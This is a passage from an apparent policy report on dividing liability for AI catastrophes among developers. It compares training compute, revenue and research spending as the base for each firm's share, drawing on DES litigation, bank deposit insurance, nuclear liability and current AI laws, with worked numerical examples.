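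Another reason sales worked for DES is that pharmacists usually filled a prescription with whatever brand they had in stock, so a patient's pill was roughly a random draw from the market. Attackers don't choose AI models at random. Nearly all of them may use the model with the weakest safeguards, even if it has only a tenth of the ordinary customers.

Some fuels come closer to satisfying the condition. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company's oil or coal produced it, so it would be sensible to divide the cost of warming among fuel producers by their past emissions. Petrol from several refiners can mix in the same storage tank. If the tank leaked and all the petrol contained the same harmful additive in the same concentration, a court could reasonably divide the damage by gallons supplied. If the concentrations differed, the court would have to count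 how much additive each refiner supplied. Damage from lead paint would be harder to divide, because pigments contain different amounts of lead in different chemical forms.

Compute, too, is a fair base only if each FLOP carries about the same danger. If one firm gets much more dangerous capability out of each FLOP than another, dividing a loss by FLOP will undercharge the more dangerous firm. Adjusting the shares for other evidence, as Wisconsin's juries could, would help, but the adjustment would have to be large if danger per FLOP varied tenfold across the industry.

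### Banks and the size of the unpaid loss

Bank deposit insurance deals with the other situation that calls for a base, where the firm that failed is known but can't pay. Deposits are the obvious base because the insurer has promised to protect them, though they can be a poor measure of how much a bank has at risk.

Two hypothetical banks each have $100 billion in assets and $10 billion of their shareholders' money (equity). The first has $90 billion in deposits. The second has $30 billion in deposits and $60 billion borrowed from investors. If the base is deposits, the first bank pays three times as much as the second. If the base is assets minus equity, they pay the same because each has a base of $90 billion.

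Another advantage of subtracting equity is that a bank owes less when it makes an unpaid loss less likely. Shareholders lose their money before depositors do, so a bank with more equity can absorb larger losses. If the second bank replaces $10 billion of borrowing with equity, its base falls to $80 billion, even though the bank is no smaller.

A residual liability scheme for AI could copy this by giving developers credit for insurance or for money set aside to compensate victims, since either would reduce the amount other firms might have to cover. The credit would not make models safer, so the scheme would still need to reward technical precautions separately.

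Two banks of the same size can hold very different assets, such as government bonds and speculative property loans, so it makes sense to combine a measure of size with measures of risk, as the US deposit insurer does. Bank supervisors can test their risk measures against a long record of bank failures. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the risk weights in an AI scheme would rest much more on judgment.

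### What nuclear liability gets from inspection

Nuclear power is a closer match for rare and very large losses. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that frontier developers have liability like the nuclear industry's for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would be the only party liable, and would have to carry insurance.

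Making one party exclusively liable removes most disputes about apportionment. Trout argues that it also lowers premiums, because insurers are less likely to pay out on several policies for one accident. But it works only if somebody can identify that party, which is far easier with a failed reactor than with an open-weight model.

The cap also doesn't settle who pays for losses above it. Trout would set it well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful rather than just less active. Government schemes would cover the risks that insurers can't. Friedman would make the other developers pay for similar losses.

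Insurers would still need to decide what to charge each developer. Nuclear accidents are too rare to price from past claims alone, so nuclear insurers study how an accident might happen and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the cover for harm to third parties, so there is little risk of a competitor winning customers by promising to inspect them less.

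The industry also polices itself. Utilities that belong to its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

This gives some support to Friedman's view that rivals can monitor one another effectively. But Trout attributes the success to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation. A formula for dividing losses would not create those conditions, and owing a share might not be enough to make AI developers inspect one another this closely.

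The simplest base for a nuclear scheme would be an equal charge for each reactor. Reactors are easy to count and very hard to hide, so the charge would be cheap to audit, but it would not reward safer operators. AI has no equally convenient unit. If each model carried an equal charge, a developer could halve its bill by combining two models into one, without making the capabilities of either less dangerous. Charging by training FLOP would at least avoid that problem, since the computation used to train both models would still count after they were combined.

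## Measure training compute, for one model and for the whole firm

Counting FLOP is harder than counting reactors, because nobody can tell from a finished model how much computation went into training it. Developers have to estimate the figure, either from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

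### Counting from the model and from the hardware

For many large language models, a short formula comes close:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. The computer does about two (a multiplication and an addition) to predict what comes next, then about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

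Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its total is therefore:

*6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

Austria's communications regulator, RTR, arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of them. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, but the model uses only 50 billion parameters for any one token. Entering the full trillion gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while entering 50 billion gives 6 × 10²⁴, a twentieth as much. A scheme that adopts the formula has to specify which parameter count to use.

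The other method starts from the chips:

*training FLOP = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation*

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a fraction of its peak speed. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, training took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5). If the true utilisation were 35%, the total would be 4.6 × 10²³.

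Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so an accountant who used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit training run could report half the true total.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, from an association of large AI companies, describes the formula as more precise and often preferable, but accepts both methods. For liability, the hardware method has the advantage that chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills leave records with other companies, while the number of training tokens may appear only in the developer's own files. A scheme could require both figures and an investigation if they differ widely.

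### What the legal thresholds include

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models and developers are subject to extra rules. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks. California's S.B. 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Most of S.B. 53's requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

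A regulator applying a threshold only needs to know whether a model is above or below it. The figure for Llama could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing either answer. In an apportionment scheme, the same error would double or halve the figure used to calculate Meta's share. So a scheme can use the definitions behind these thresholds, but it has to define the details more strictly.

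Most of those details concern what happens after pre-training, the long first training run on a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on the later stages, and Epoch warns that regulatory frameworks often fail to account for them.

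S.B. 53 covers some of this later work. Its threshold includes compute from the original run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under the Commission's wider general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

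That includes synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes only the first two of the six operations in the formula, so the added compute can be small. If a 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, that adds about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

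Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. This is reasonable for data that somebody else published years ago. But on a literal reading, a developer could publish its own synthetic data, train on it the next day and exclude the compute used to generate it. A liability scheme should count the compute that the developer or an affiliate used to generate synthetic data, whether or not the data was published.

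| Item | European Commission | S.B. 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | No separate rule |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, with rejected samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Failed experiments left out | Not mentioned | Abandoned versions left out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
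| Permitted error | 30% | Not mentioned | 5%, for approximations |

(The Commission also leaves out the compute that trained a teacher model in distillation, which needs a rule of its own.)

The permitted error can change what a firm owes by billions of dollars. In the example that opened the report, A, B and C did 50%, 30% and 20% of the training computation, so A owed $50 billion of the $100 billion loss. The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it, so A could report 38.5 units instead of 50. If B and C report accurately, A's share falls to 43.5% and it saves $6.5 billion without breaking the rule. With a 5% tolerance, the most A could save is about $1.3 billion. The Commission allows a wide margin partly because developers must often estimate the total before training ends, but a liability scheme can wait for the final figures.

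### Exempting safety work

A charge on FLOP also makes safety testing more expensive. The Commission partly avoids this by letting developers exclude compute used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), provided the work is purely diagnostic and doesn't improve the model's capabilities.

The firm with 40 of the scheme's 100 units has an expected charge of $400 million a year. If it used 5 of those units for safety tests and the scheme exempts them, the firm has 35 of 95 units and expects to pay about $368 million. If it also passes off 5 units of ordinary training as safety work, it has 30 of 90 units and expects to pay about $333 million, so the false label saves it about $35 million a year.

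Catching it would be difficult, because the same computation can serve both purposes. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it better at following instructions in general. A red team might have a model attempt 10,000 break-ins on test networks as a diagnostic, and six months later the developer might use the successful attempts as synthetic data to train the next model.

A narrower exemption would cover only tests whose outputs never enter training, and would require the developer to open a log before each test begins. A cap of, say, 5% of the firm's compute would limit the damage from cheating that auditors missed. But the exemption would still reward a developer for how much compute it used on safety, so a large, badly designed test would earn as much as a good one of the same size. It may be better to exempt a small, well-defined category of tests, so that the scheme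 doesn't discourage them, and to reward results through a risk weight.

### From one model to the whole firm

If a scheme counted only each firm's largest model, a firm with ten dangerous models could owe the same as a firm with one. Adding up the totals for every model, however, would count shared pre-training more than once. Suppose a developer uses 80 units of compute to pre-train a model and then 5 units on each of three products made from it. Each product has a total of 85 units, so the three add up to 255, although the firm used only 95. The Commission would avoid this error by treating the three as one model, since it regards a provider's later work on a pre-trained model as part of the same model's life. Cumulative compute avoids it more directly by counting each training run once.

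The Forum also recommends that a developer with several versions of one model report only the best of them in each six-month period. This spares regulators near-identical safety reports, but it would leave the compute used for the other versions out of the firm's total.

Counting the whole firm's compute also helps when a newer model has a smaller final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included. If liability had been apportioned by the final run of each firm's latest model, OpenAI's share would have fallen while it was spending more on research.

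### Whether experiments count

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. OpenAI spent about $2 billion more on computing to serve users, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the same estimate.

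| Use of OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Estimated cost | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Serving users | $2 billion | 29% |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from published reports and made its own estimate of the cost of training the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The estimate covers one company in one year and is in dollars instead of FLOP. But 10% and 100% of research computing are so far apart that the choice of what to measure would matter a great deal even if the estimate were badly off.

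The argument for leaving experiments out is that counting them can make a pioneer pay for research that also benefits its imitators. Epoch points out that a competitor that learns what works from the leading developers could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Suppose a leader uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on a final run, while a follower uses 10 on each and ends up with an equally dangerous model. They would split the loss equally if only final runs counted, but the leader would pay 83% if experiments counted too, because it used 100 units in total to the follower's 20.

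On the other hand, the follower's model would not exist without the leader's experiments, so the leader arguably added to the danger twice. Developers also decide for themselves where experiments end and the final run begins. A firm could call the first nine-tenths of a run an experiment and then claim to start training from the result. The Commission prevents this by counting the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. It is harder to deal with a developer that tries twenty training recipes at nearly full size and releases the best model, because the other nineteen contributed only through what its staff learned from them.

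A measure of the whole firm's training compute should probably include experiments. Including them will overcharge some pioneers, but auditors would not have to decide what each of several thousand runs was for. If a pioneer's models are no more dangerous than its rivals', a risk weight can correct part of the overcharge.

### Which years to include

A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses a measure close to cumulative compute. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would cover a developer that had spent over $100 million on computing to develop models in the previous 12 months and over $5 million on the model in question. CSIS suggests that the yearly total was meant to cover developers like China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to train but followed hundreds of experiments.

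The bill counts dollars. If a loss were divided on that basis, a developer with a good discount from its cloud provider would owe less than a rival that did identical training. S.B. 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with this by pricing compute at the average market rate for cloud computing, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Counting FLOP instead of dollars also avoids the problem, because the number of operations doesn't depend on what the developer paid for them.

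Twelve months is also too short for harm that takes years to appear, and the ARCH bill's five-year period for published weights is a natural alternative. The choice of period has a large effect on each firm's share when one firm is old and steady and the other is new and growing fast. Suppose two such firms divide a $100 billion loss. The old firm did 10 units of training in each of the past five years, while the new firm did none for three years, then 10 units, then 40.

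| Window | Old firm pays | New firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Last year only | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Five years, all equal | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Five years, each worth half the next | $30 billion | $70 billion |

The argument for giving old compute less weight is that developers keep learning to do more with each FLOP. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a FLOP from two years ago produced as much capability as an eighth of a FLOP does today. The equivalent is about 30% of a FLOP at the slow end of the range and less than 4% at the fast end. If a legislature weighted old compute by efficiency, its choice of rate within this range could shift billions of dollars between old and new firms.

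The weight also probably shouldn't fall this fast, because a model doesn't become less capable when newer ones are cheaper to train. If it is open-weight, people can keep using it indefinitely and apply newer fine-tuning methods to it. A compromise would keep a training run at full weight while anyone can still use the resulting model, and reduce the run's weight once the developer has withdrawn the model. Developers would then have a reason to retire old models, though they could never fully withdraw those whose weights they had published. The weight given to experiments, which leave no model for anyone to use, could start falling immediately.

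### Better methods and computation at the time of use

Uneven progress in efficiency is a more basic problem than the choice of window. Firms keep their best methods secret, so some improve faster than others, and their shares of total compute change even if the danger of their models does not. If one firm can build a given model with 20 units of compute and its rival needs 40, the two models may be equally dangerous, yet the first firm pays a third of the loss and the second two-thirds.

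Apportioning liability by training compute would also give firms another reason to look for such methods. A developer that halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability would spend less on chips and bear a smaller share of the liability. When the method leaks, smaller groups can afford the capability too.

A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes less selective each year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. The Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). An apportionment base needs a threshold only to exempt small developers.

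*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* broadly favours thresholds, but recommends them only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, such as an evaluation of what they can do. The results would then determine what precautions the developer should take. Dividing a loss by compute relies on compute much more heavily, because it treats a model trained with twice the FLOP as twice the risk. Judging how well compute predicts danger requires evidence on where danger arises.

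A model's capability also depends on how much compute is used to run it. A model can reason at length before it answers, or attempt a task thousands of times until it succeeds. Suppose an attacker has a 405-billion-parameter model try 10,000 times to break into a network, writing a million tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 0.02% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and none of it would appear in the developer's training total.

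Adding the computation that serves users would capture some of this. For OpenAI, it would have raised the 2024 total from $5 billion to $7 billion. But nearly all of that extra computation goes to answering harmless questions, so the base would become partly a measure of usage. It would also miss an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, because the developer doesn't pay for those chips.

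### What auditors can check

Outsiders know very little about the compute behind the newest closed models. CSIS found that, as of May 2026, Epoch was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, all released in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A model can be missing from the list simply because its developer has published too little for anyone to estimate its compute, so CSIS seems too quick to conclude that S.B. 53 would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers. In an article the same month, Epoch AI said it had no great estimate of the compute used by each of the five best-resourced frontier developers.

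A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to report, and a regulator could keep the details of each run confidential and publish only the totals.

Somebody would then have to check the reports, and cloud companies could do so because they already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud (2024)* proposes that they use this information for "compute accounting", an estimate of how much computation a customer has consumed. They don't need to know what the customer was doing, because the customer's total use sets an upper limit on any single training run.

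The same limit would work for a whole firm. A developer would start with all the computing it had bought or rented, then subtract whatever part it could prove had served users. If it kept no records of the split, the full amount would count, much as under Washington's rule for DES makers. On Epoch's figures for 2024, OpenAI's base would have been 40% larger if it had proved nothing.

Power capacity can serve as a second check on declared compute. Epoch AI used the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to estimate how many chips they hold. An auditor could then convert such an estimate into FLOP. Suppose a 100-megawatt site needs 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and networking, so it can run about 71,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, the site can do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A developer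 that used the whole site and declared 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training would have to explain how it used the remaining capacity.

Some developers rent computing capacity from one another, so a firm may train models at a site it doesn't own. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Rented compute should count towards the total of the firm that uses it. If both firms have to report the lease, comparing their reports can reveal omissions.

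Penalties would need to match what a firm could gain by lying. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. Under-reporting by as much as A did earlier would save $6.5 billion after a catastrophe, or about $65 million a year in expectation if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%. A $600 million fine would outweigh that expected gain if auditors had more than about an 11% chance of catching the lie. After a catastrophe, the same fine would be far too small to offset the gain, which is another reason to set the shares beforehand.

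Auditors will find it harder to catch a run that a developer never declares. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats this as a separate problem from checking declared runs. A large run needs thousands of chips for weeks, so it is difficult to hide from a company that rents them out. But a developer that owns its data centre has no rental company to report it, and could attribute a secret run's chip use to heavy customer demand. To test that claim, an auditor would need records of the requests the firm's models served.

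## Measure revenue and research spending

Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit the sales of large companies, and investors and tax authorities examine the results. But "revenue" can mean several different amounts for the same firm, so a statute would have to specify which one to use.

### AI revenue or all revenue

Suppose a technology company earns $400 billion a year, of which $20 billion comes from AI, and a specialist laboratory earns $40 billion, all of it from AI. If they split a loss by total revenue, the technology company pays 91%, compared with a third if they split it by AI revenue. Total revenue is easier to audit, but using it would increase the share paid by SpaceX, which owns xAI, because of its revenue from rocket launches. Counting only AI revenue avoids this. California's judges similarly counted only the DES that doctors prescribed to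 prevent miscarriage.

Each developer's share also depends on whether the base is worldwide or domestic sales. Suppose two developers each earn $40 billion, one with 80% of its sales in the United States and the other with 40%. If only American sales count, the first pays two-thirds of a loss and the second pays a third. But an attacker abroad could use either model against an American power grid, so worldwide revenue is probably a better measure of the danger each developer poses.

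### Sales through cloud partners

Many businesses buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

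If a customer pays Anthropic $100 through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the sale gross, booking the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). OpenAI reports some partner sales net, booking only the part it receives. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, puts that part at 20 cents of each dollar, citing unnamed sources.

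The Decoder reports that both methods follow US accounting rules. Under those rules, the method depends on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale, roughly the party that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A statute that defined the base only as "revenue under US accounting rules" would therefore let each developer keep its own method.

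In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI had about $10 billion. To compare them gross, we can add OpenAI's missing partner sales, which Albergotti's source put at up to $8 billion a year, or $2 billion a quarter. (That estimate dates from April, so it may now be too low.)

Comparing net revenue requires subtracting Anthropic's partner fees. Axios' unnamed source said this would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. The company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) suggests a larger cut. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, who include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. That increase alone is about 17% of the period's $16.3 billion revenue.

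If these two firms had to divide a $100 billion loss, the bills would be roughly:

| Method | Anthropic pays | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own method | $62.9 billion | $37.1 billion |
| Both gross | $58.6 billion | $41.4 billion |
| Both net, with 17% off Anthropic's revenue | $58.5 billion | $41.5 billion |

On these rough figures, the choice between gross and net revenue hardly matters, but mixing the two adds over $4 billion to Anthropic's bill. The scheme also needs to define "net" carefully. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue and states its revenue before deducting that share. If the scheme subtracted this payment too, Anthropic's bill would rise to about $63.8 billion.

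Gross revenue is probably a better measure than net revenue. Under a net measure, a developer could reduce its share of liability by moving customers from its own website to a cloud partner, even if they used its models just as much. But Google and Microsoft both develop and resell models, so a gross measure could count the same sale twice, as with the DES that Lilly sold in bulk to other drug companies. The scheme should count the customer's full payment once and assign it to the model's developer.

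### Booked revenue or run rate

AI developers often publicise a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies one month of subscription revenue by 12. Accounting rules don't define a run rate, so firms can change how they calculate it.

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. By November the figure was $50 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes part of the change to accounting treatment. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was $71 billion. Its share of the two companies' combined revenue is 50.4% using OpenAI's first figure and 58.7% using the second, which would add $8.3 billion to Anthropic's portion of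 a $100 billion loss.

Booked revenue, the sales a firm records in its accounts, avoids this problem but can be badly out of date. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in all of 2025, then nearly four times as much in one quarter of 2026. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of that quarter's revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A share calculated from the previous year's accounts would therefore mostly reflect models customers had already replaced. Using the latest two quarters would shorten the delay without relying on a projection.

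The latest figures vary in reliability. Outsiders had no audited accounts for Anthropic until it published its IPO filing, as Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* pointed out in September. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited figures for later months. Anthropic's 2025 figure below comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and its later figures from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. OpenAI's come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Microsoft's comes from Where's Your Ed At, a blog that is very critical of the AI industry.

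| Developer | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion in 2025 | From annual accounts, which must be audited |
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion in July–September 2026 | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | $81 billion run rate on 31 October 2026 | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion in July–September 2026 | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion run rate at the end of November 2026 | Press report |
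| Microsoft | $37 billion AI run rate | Company-stated |
| Google and Meta | No comparable AI figure | – |

### AI inside other products

Google and Meta are missing from the table because they earn much of their return on AI through advertising and other products. Where's Your Ed At complains that neither company explains its AI returns. Meta did report that doubling the compute behind GEM, a model for its advertising business, raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% in late 2025, but we can't work out from this how much of Meta's revenue to count. A model that chooses adverts would also be little use to an attacker, so the scheme should probably leave out the revenue it brings in.

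Revenue from general-purpose chatbots is harder to measure when they are sold in a bundle. Suppose a company has 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month for file storage, office software and a chatbot. It collects $24 billion a year. If it attributes a quarter of this to the chatbot, its AI revenue is $6 billion, and if it attributes three-quarters, $18 billion. If the other firms in the scheme earn $40 billion between them, the company's share is either 13% or 31%. On a $100 billion loss, the company's choice of attribution changes its liability by about $18 billion.

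A regulator could start with the accounting rules for bundles, which split the price according to what each item would cost on its own. That doesn't work for a chatbot that comes free with a search engine. The regulator could estimate what the chatbot's users would have paid for a similar subscription, but the base would then depend more on the number of users than on revenue.

OpenAI also introduced advertising on ChatGPT this year, and only about 8.5% of its weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If the scheme counted revenue from subscriptions but not from adverts, a developer could lower its share of liability by making its chatbot free.

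Even a published figure for AI revenue may measure the wrong thing. Where's Your Ed At attributes at least 71% of Microsoft's annualised AI revenue to OpenAI. To the extent that OpenAI is paying to rent computers, counting this revenue would assign Microsoft liability for running data centres rather than for developing models.

### The case for revenue

A listed developer that hid sales to reduce its liability would look less successful to its investors, and it could face a fraud case if they found out. No similar pressure discourages a developer from under-reporting its compute. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its listing until 2027, so a statute would need to require audited accounts from private developers too.

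Revenue also has the advantage that a developer can run more safety tests without increasing its share.

Lawmakers already use revenue thresholds. CSIS finds that American frontier AI bills often combine a FLOP threshold with one for revenue or compute cost. The $500 million revenue threshold in S.B. 53 includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times that amount, so the company would have exceeded the threshold under either accounting method, but dividing a loss requires a more precise revenue figure.

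Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a firm can pay, which weakens another argument for using it as the base. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to the report that PYMNTS cites. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it had raised $141.1 billion from investors, so its ability to pay came much more from fundraising than from sales. It has also promised much of its future income to suppliers, with long-term purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

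### Danger without revenue

A laboratory with no product has no revenue. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. While it keeps to that plan, it would owe nothing under a revenue base, even if somebody stole a dangerous model from it.

Companies with customers also use their models internally. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest paid for training, research and running Claude inside the company. An accident during that work could be as serious as one involving a customer, but revenue doesn't measure how much of that work a company does.

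Open-weight models have a similar problem. If a developer publishes a model for free and other companies charge customers to run it, those companies get the revenue, and the developer's share stays close to zero however many people use the model.

Price cuts can even reduce a developer's revenue while use of its model rises. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because the newer model has a lower price and is more efficient. If a developer's customers pay 40% less for each task and request 50% more tasks, its revenue falls by 10%. If it and one rival had each earned $40 billion, and the rival's revenue stays the same, the developer's share of their combined revenue drops from 50% to 47.4%, even though attackers have more opportunities to misuse its model and can do so more cheaply.

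Under a revenue base, a developer that turns away dangerous customers reduces its share of liability only slightly. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. If Anthropic had refused 6% of its third-quarter sales, its share of the two companies' combined revenue with OpenAI would have fallen from 62.9% to 61.5%. With a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion loss, that would save Anthropic about $14 million a year in expected liability, but it would lose about $4 billion a year in sales.

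### Research spending as an alternative

Apportioning liability by research spending would cover a laboratory that sells nothing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes using research spending to decide which companies must follow frontier safety rules. It argues that such rules should apply to large developers as a whole, because a threshold for individual models soon goes out of date. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill.

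They also point out that some dangers come from the developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination. Lawmakers can also keep track of a few large companies more easily than they can follow changes in how models work.

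One sample rule covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Variations include a rule that counts only spending on compute and one that applies if either compute or total research spending passes a set amount. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the companies at the frontier.

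Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose dividing losses by research spending, but an example shows how the result would differ from dividing them by revenue. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue spends $3 billion on research. One rival earns $40 billion and spends $12 billion on research, and another earns $60 billion and spends $15 billion. Under a revenue base, the laboratory pays nothing towards a $100 billion loss and its rivals pay $40 billion and $60 billion. The laboratory pays $10 billion under a research base, and its rivals pay $40 billion and $50 billion.

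Spending also reflects some work that training compute doesn't measure. If a developer pays researchers to find a method that halves the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model, their salaries count even though the developer's training compute falls. But counting dollars again favours a developer with cheap chips, and this measure also favours one that pays low wages.

Research spending also has a bundling problem, because a diversified company must separate its AI research from its other research and development. Even at a specialist firm, the line between research and serving customers is unclear. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between the two, according to Tom's Hardware. Tax records could provide a partial check. The United States gives companies a tax credit for qualifying research, so a developer that relabelled research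 spending as the cost of serving customers might have to give up some of its credit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers would struggle to stay below the threshold by splitting their research among several companies, because courts and regulators already have ways to look past such arrangements and the evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier. A $1 billion threshold would exempt those developers. Removing it would bring them in, but imitators would still owe much less than pioneers, as they would under a compute base that counted experiments.

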